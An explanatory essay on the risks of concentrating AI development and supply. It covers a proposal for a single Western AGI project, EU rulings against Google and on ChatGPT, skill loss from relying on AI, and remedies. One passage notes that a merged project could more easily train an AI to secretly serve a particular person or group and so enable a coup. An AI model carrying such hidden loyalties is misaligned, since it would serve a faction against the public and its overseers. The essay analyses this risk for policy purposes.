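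Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined an extreme case of concentration in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought. They asked what would change if all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, merged into a single project.

A single project would face less pressure to neglect safety to beat its rivals. It would have fewer security systems to break into and could use the government's best protection, so fewer criminals and hostile states would obtain the model. Merging the computing power might also give the United States a longer lead over China, which would let it slow down when the technology became most dangerous.

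Hadshar and Davidson gave a counterargument to each of these. China might merge its own projects in response, leaving the gap unchanged. A single project would be a more valuable target, so it would attract earlier and more determined attacks, and if it grew large enough it would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several small projects. Governments could regulate racing and demand strong security without a merger. Rivals also inspect one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible, and a single project would have no competitors to give it that incentive.

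They concluded that the overall effect is very unclear. Their tentative guess was that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would work closely with the government and could keep its best models to itself, since no competitor would force it to sell them. Someone could more easily train the AI to secretly serve a particular person or group, which would make a coup easier. Written checks and balances could limit these risks, but a powerful project might ignore them in a way it couldn't ignore a competitor.

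This judgement depends on how dangerous AI itself is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people estimate. Someone who thinks this risk is much greater than the risk of a coup could accept all their reasoning and still want a single project.

They also suggest intermediate arrangements. One project could train and test the basic model, then be required to share it with many companies, which would adapt it and sell access. Or several projects could continue, but need a central body's approval before trying to train a much more capable system. Either arrangement would centralise the dangerous step while leaving customers a choice of providers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) later explored a joint project between governments. That work is unfinished, and Forethought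 doesn't plan to continue it.

They compared one project with several, so the comparison applies less to a market with three or four leaders. In such a market, the claim that concentration stops dangerous abilities from spreading is weaker, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking skills by less than a year. That delay gives defenders time to fix their software. To stop the spread altogether, governments would have to restrict open models too, and customers would lose their best backup if a supplier fails or withdraws its product.

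Regulators can also supervise large systems closely without limiting how many there are. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that its search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits and give researchers access to data. The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search has 159.1 million. Auditing ten services of that size would be more work for the regulator, but feasible.

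Defenders of concentration also argue that extra suppliers would add little variety if their models make the same mistakes. The evidence on correlated errors largely supports them. But variety is only one reason to want more suppliers. Two companies whose models fail on the same questions still compete on price, and one can keep running when the other breaks down.

### The learning that users don't count

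The first argument against accepting concentration is that a learning externality leads people to rely on AI more than is best for them as a group.

Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop learning before AI can do the work. Suppose training as a radiologist costs a student $100,000 and will raise her lifetime earnings by $130,000. If she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will take over the job, the expected return falls to $91,000 and she trains for something else. Enough decisions like hers will leave hospitals short of radiologists, which gives them a reason to automate even if the AI isn't very good, so the forecast can help bring about automation even if it was inaccurate.

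Defenders of concentration can accept all of this and still deny that it counts against their position. The usual remedy for an externality like this is to pay people for the benefit they give others, and a government can do that however many AI suppliers there are. AI also benefits people who didn't pay for it, for example when someone uses it to write free software or a published proof. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

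Centralised decision-making weakens the incentive to learn. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, a manager who loses control of her café has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood. They expect people across society to invest less in their own skills as they lose control over decisions. Paying for forum posts would not fix this, and a remedy would have to return some of the decisions to the people who lost them.

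### A loss that cannot be undone

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974, using the example of developing wild land, that an irreversible decision deserves extra caution when more information is expected. Since a flooded valley can't be restored, leaving it alone this year keeps open the choice of whether to dam it next year.

The same reasoning applies to skills. Suppose, using invented figures, that full reliance on AI adds 2 per cent to output, while reliance combined with regular unaided practice adds 1.5 per cent. There is some chance that full reliance will reduce output by 10 per cent from year 20 onwards. In year 10 everybody learns whether the danger is real, but by then a society that has relied fully on AI can no longer avoid the loss. The discount rate is 3 per cent.

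- If society had to choose once and for all, it should keep up the practice when the chance of the loss is above about 9 per cent.
- If it can drop the practice in year 10 on learning that the danger was imaginary, it should keep it up until then when the chance is above about 2.5 per cent.
- Giving up AI entirely for the first ten years, and afterwards using it in whichever way proved safe, would beat full reliance only when the chance is above about 10 per cent.

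Critics are therefore right that a society can have good reason for caution before it knows how large the loss is. But the example supports precautions that give up little much better than those that give up a lot. It also assumes that waiting will show how large the loss is. If skills fade only where people rely fully on AI, a country where everyone holds back will have learned nothing new by year 10. It would learn more if some hospitals relied on AI, others kept up their practice, and researchers compared them. Neither side usually mentions this benefit of variety.

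Defenders can also dispute that the loss is permanent, since Fogbank was eventually remade. And caution causes irreversible harm too. A patient who dies because a hospital delayed adopting a better diagnostic tool doesn't benefit when the hospital adopts it ten years later.

### Who gains and who loses

The break-even formula adds up gains and losses as if one person received them all. But a generation that takes the gain from AI and leaves its grandchildren without experts is choosing for other people, unlike someone who borrows money and repays it with interest herself. In 1928 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight merely because they come later. If the discount rate r is set to zero for that reason, any permanent loss above 2 per cent outweighs the permanent gain of 2 per cent, however long the loss takes to arrive.

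However, future generations will also inherit what AI has produced, such as new medicines, proofs and buildings. If they are much richer than people today, asking today's poor to give up cheap advice for future people is hard to defend as fair. A saver who can't afford a financial adviser gains more from a good AI than a banker does.

People alive at the same time also gain and lose unequally. Siddarth and colleagues wrote that the limited productivity gains of recent decades went overwhelmingly to the owners of capital and a narrow technical and financial elite. When a firm automates an entry-level job, a beginner whom nobody hires bears much of the loss, while the firm's shareholders and customers get most of the benefit. The winners could compensate her and still be better off, which economists often treat as a point in favour of a change, but she remains worse off unless they actually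 do so.

### From economic to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways economic centralisation can bring political power. Large firms with a lot to gain can afford to lobby, while each of their customers loses too little to make organising worthwhile. Firms whose AI answers questions and summarises the news can influence what people know about politics. Over the longer run, people who see less reward for education may take less part in public life.

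Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), which found that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Critics have since pointed out that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most of the policies in that data, so it is hard to tell whose preferences prevailed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether the people in charge are accountable.

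Siddarth and colleagues are more alarmed. They argue that trying to build an independent machine intelligence leads to centralisation, because it calls for putting the most resources into a system with the fewest people involved. Their example is Microsoft's investment of $1 billion through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They compare this with Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, and find about the same investment per employee in 1975. The comparison is vivid but loose, because Gosplan directed a whole country's investment and Soviet citizens couldn't take their business elsewhere.

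Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry for a different reason. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers with wages, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does those jobs, people keep their votes but lose that leverage. Their main historical comparison is with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit predicts that states that don't need their citizens will be less likely to be democratic.

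This also threatens the plan to use the gains to repair the damage. If a government taxes AI companies and pays people an income, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it turns an economic problem into a political one.

Norway became rich from oil as an established democracy and stayed one, which again suggests that the outcome isn't fixed. That is hopeful for countries with strong institutions, though AI, unlike oil, could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

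Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster and hardly anybody resists. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, as they have over earlier technologies, so trends may stall, split or reverse. This is a strong objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself expects the conflict to be disruptive.

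The number of AI suppliers matters more for some harms than for others. CBS News describes a hypothetical hammer factory owner who wants to keep his staff but has to replace them with robots because a competitor has done so. Since competition forces him to do this, breaking up the robots' maker wouldn't help and might lower the robots' price. The number of suppliers matters a great deal for lobbying and control over information. The US order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June also suggests that a government can more easily control what its citizens can ask AI when there are three companies than when there are fifty.

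### Remedies, and which are in force

The table matches a remedy to each of the three kinds of centralisation.

| What is centralised | Remedy | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI models | Competition and interoperability rules | EU orders to Google binding since July; main effects due in 2027; Google has appealed |
| Decisions | Protected practice without AI, so that people on the spot can judge and overrule it | In use in a few settings; otherwise proposals |
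| The answers people get | Public funding for shared human knowledge | Ordinary research funding exists; paying for it with a tax on AI is a proposal |

Interoperability means that one company's product has to work with its rivals'. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding decisions against Google under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest platforms. One requires Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android phone features as its own Gemini, and the other requires it to share search data (*Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

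The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that the phone decision covers 11 features. Google must open six to any app whose user consents, including the microphone, the camera and the ability to respond to a spoken wake word. For the other five, such as operating other apps on the user's behalf, Google may require a certificate from an approved outside body. Google must comply by 1 August 2027. The Law Society Gazette's *Google must act on EU DMA guidance* (2026) reports that Google must start supplying search data earlier, from January 2027, and that companies whose AI chatbots search the web can buy it too.

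Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions and to suspend them in the meantime. Google says the rules would weaken privacy and security protections for millions of Europeans. An assistant that can read a screen and send messages is a serious risk in the wrong hands, which is why the certificates exist. But Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that they give Google back some of the control that an earlier draft had taken away. Google can't cancel an assistant's certificate, but it can withdraw approval from the body that issued it.

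Such rules can also leave users without a product. Apple held back its new Siri AI in the EU, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). Apple blames regulators for rejecting its safer design, while the Commission says Apple failed to find a design that met EU standards and then asked for a full exemption.

The orders reduce the advantage of owning the phone but not the cost of training a model, so a new assistant that reaches Android users may still run on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules for model developers, such as making the leading one sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Von Thun wants the law to require agents to act for their users, not their owners. France's competition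 authority also examined the market for agents in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), but such opinions are not binding.

More competition can't maintain a radiologist's skill at reading scans without AI. A hospital could maintain it by having her read scans unaided every tenth day. If AI lets her read 20 per cent more scans a day, the hospital would lose a tenth of that gain. Patients need not be worse off if the AI checks her readings after she has made them. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, has proposed something similar, which she described to CBS News as "strategic friction", meaning fixed points at which a person has to do some of the work.

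Some fields already protect unaided practice. Certain programming contests ban AI, and in 2013 the US aviation regulator found a rise in handling errors and advised airlines, though it did not require them, to let pilots fly by hand more often. Most employers have a reason to skip such practice, because competitors that skip it have lower costs. Professional bodies could remove that advantage by requiring unaided practice of all licence holders. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count laws that require a human to approve decisions among the limits on centralisation. Unaided practice would give those laws meaning, because somebody who has forgotten how to do the work can't judge what she is approving.

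Reducing homogeneity requires sources of knowledge that don't all pass through similar models. Governments already fund research, and they could also pay for fresh measurements, separate teams working on the same problem, and the forums and trade journals that act as local aggregators. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important fields. Even a 1 per cent tax on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $168 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the Wikimedia Foundation spends in a year. Unlike a cap on the accuracy of AI advice, a tax would leave users with the best answers available.

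Funding can help someone write up a rare fault, but it can't make others read it. A government that chooses which knowledge to fund also centralises that choice, though several independent funds would reduce this risk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list, without endorsing them, social wealth funds, trusts that manage data for the people who supply it, and payments for that data.

Kulveit and colleagues expect measures that limit AI to be stopgaps. The more a rule reduces output, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. These problems are serious for a ban or a steep tax, but much smaller for setting aside one day in ten for practice or charging a levy of 1 per cent.
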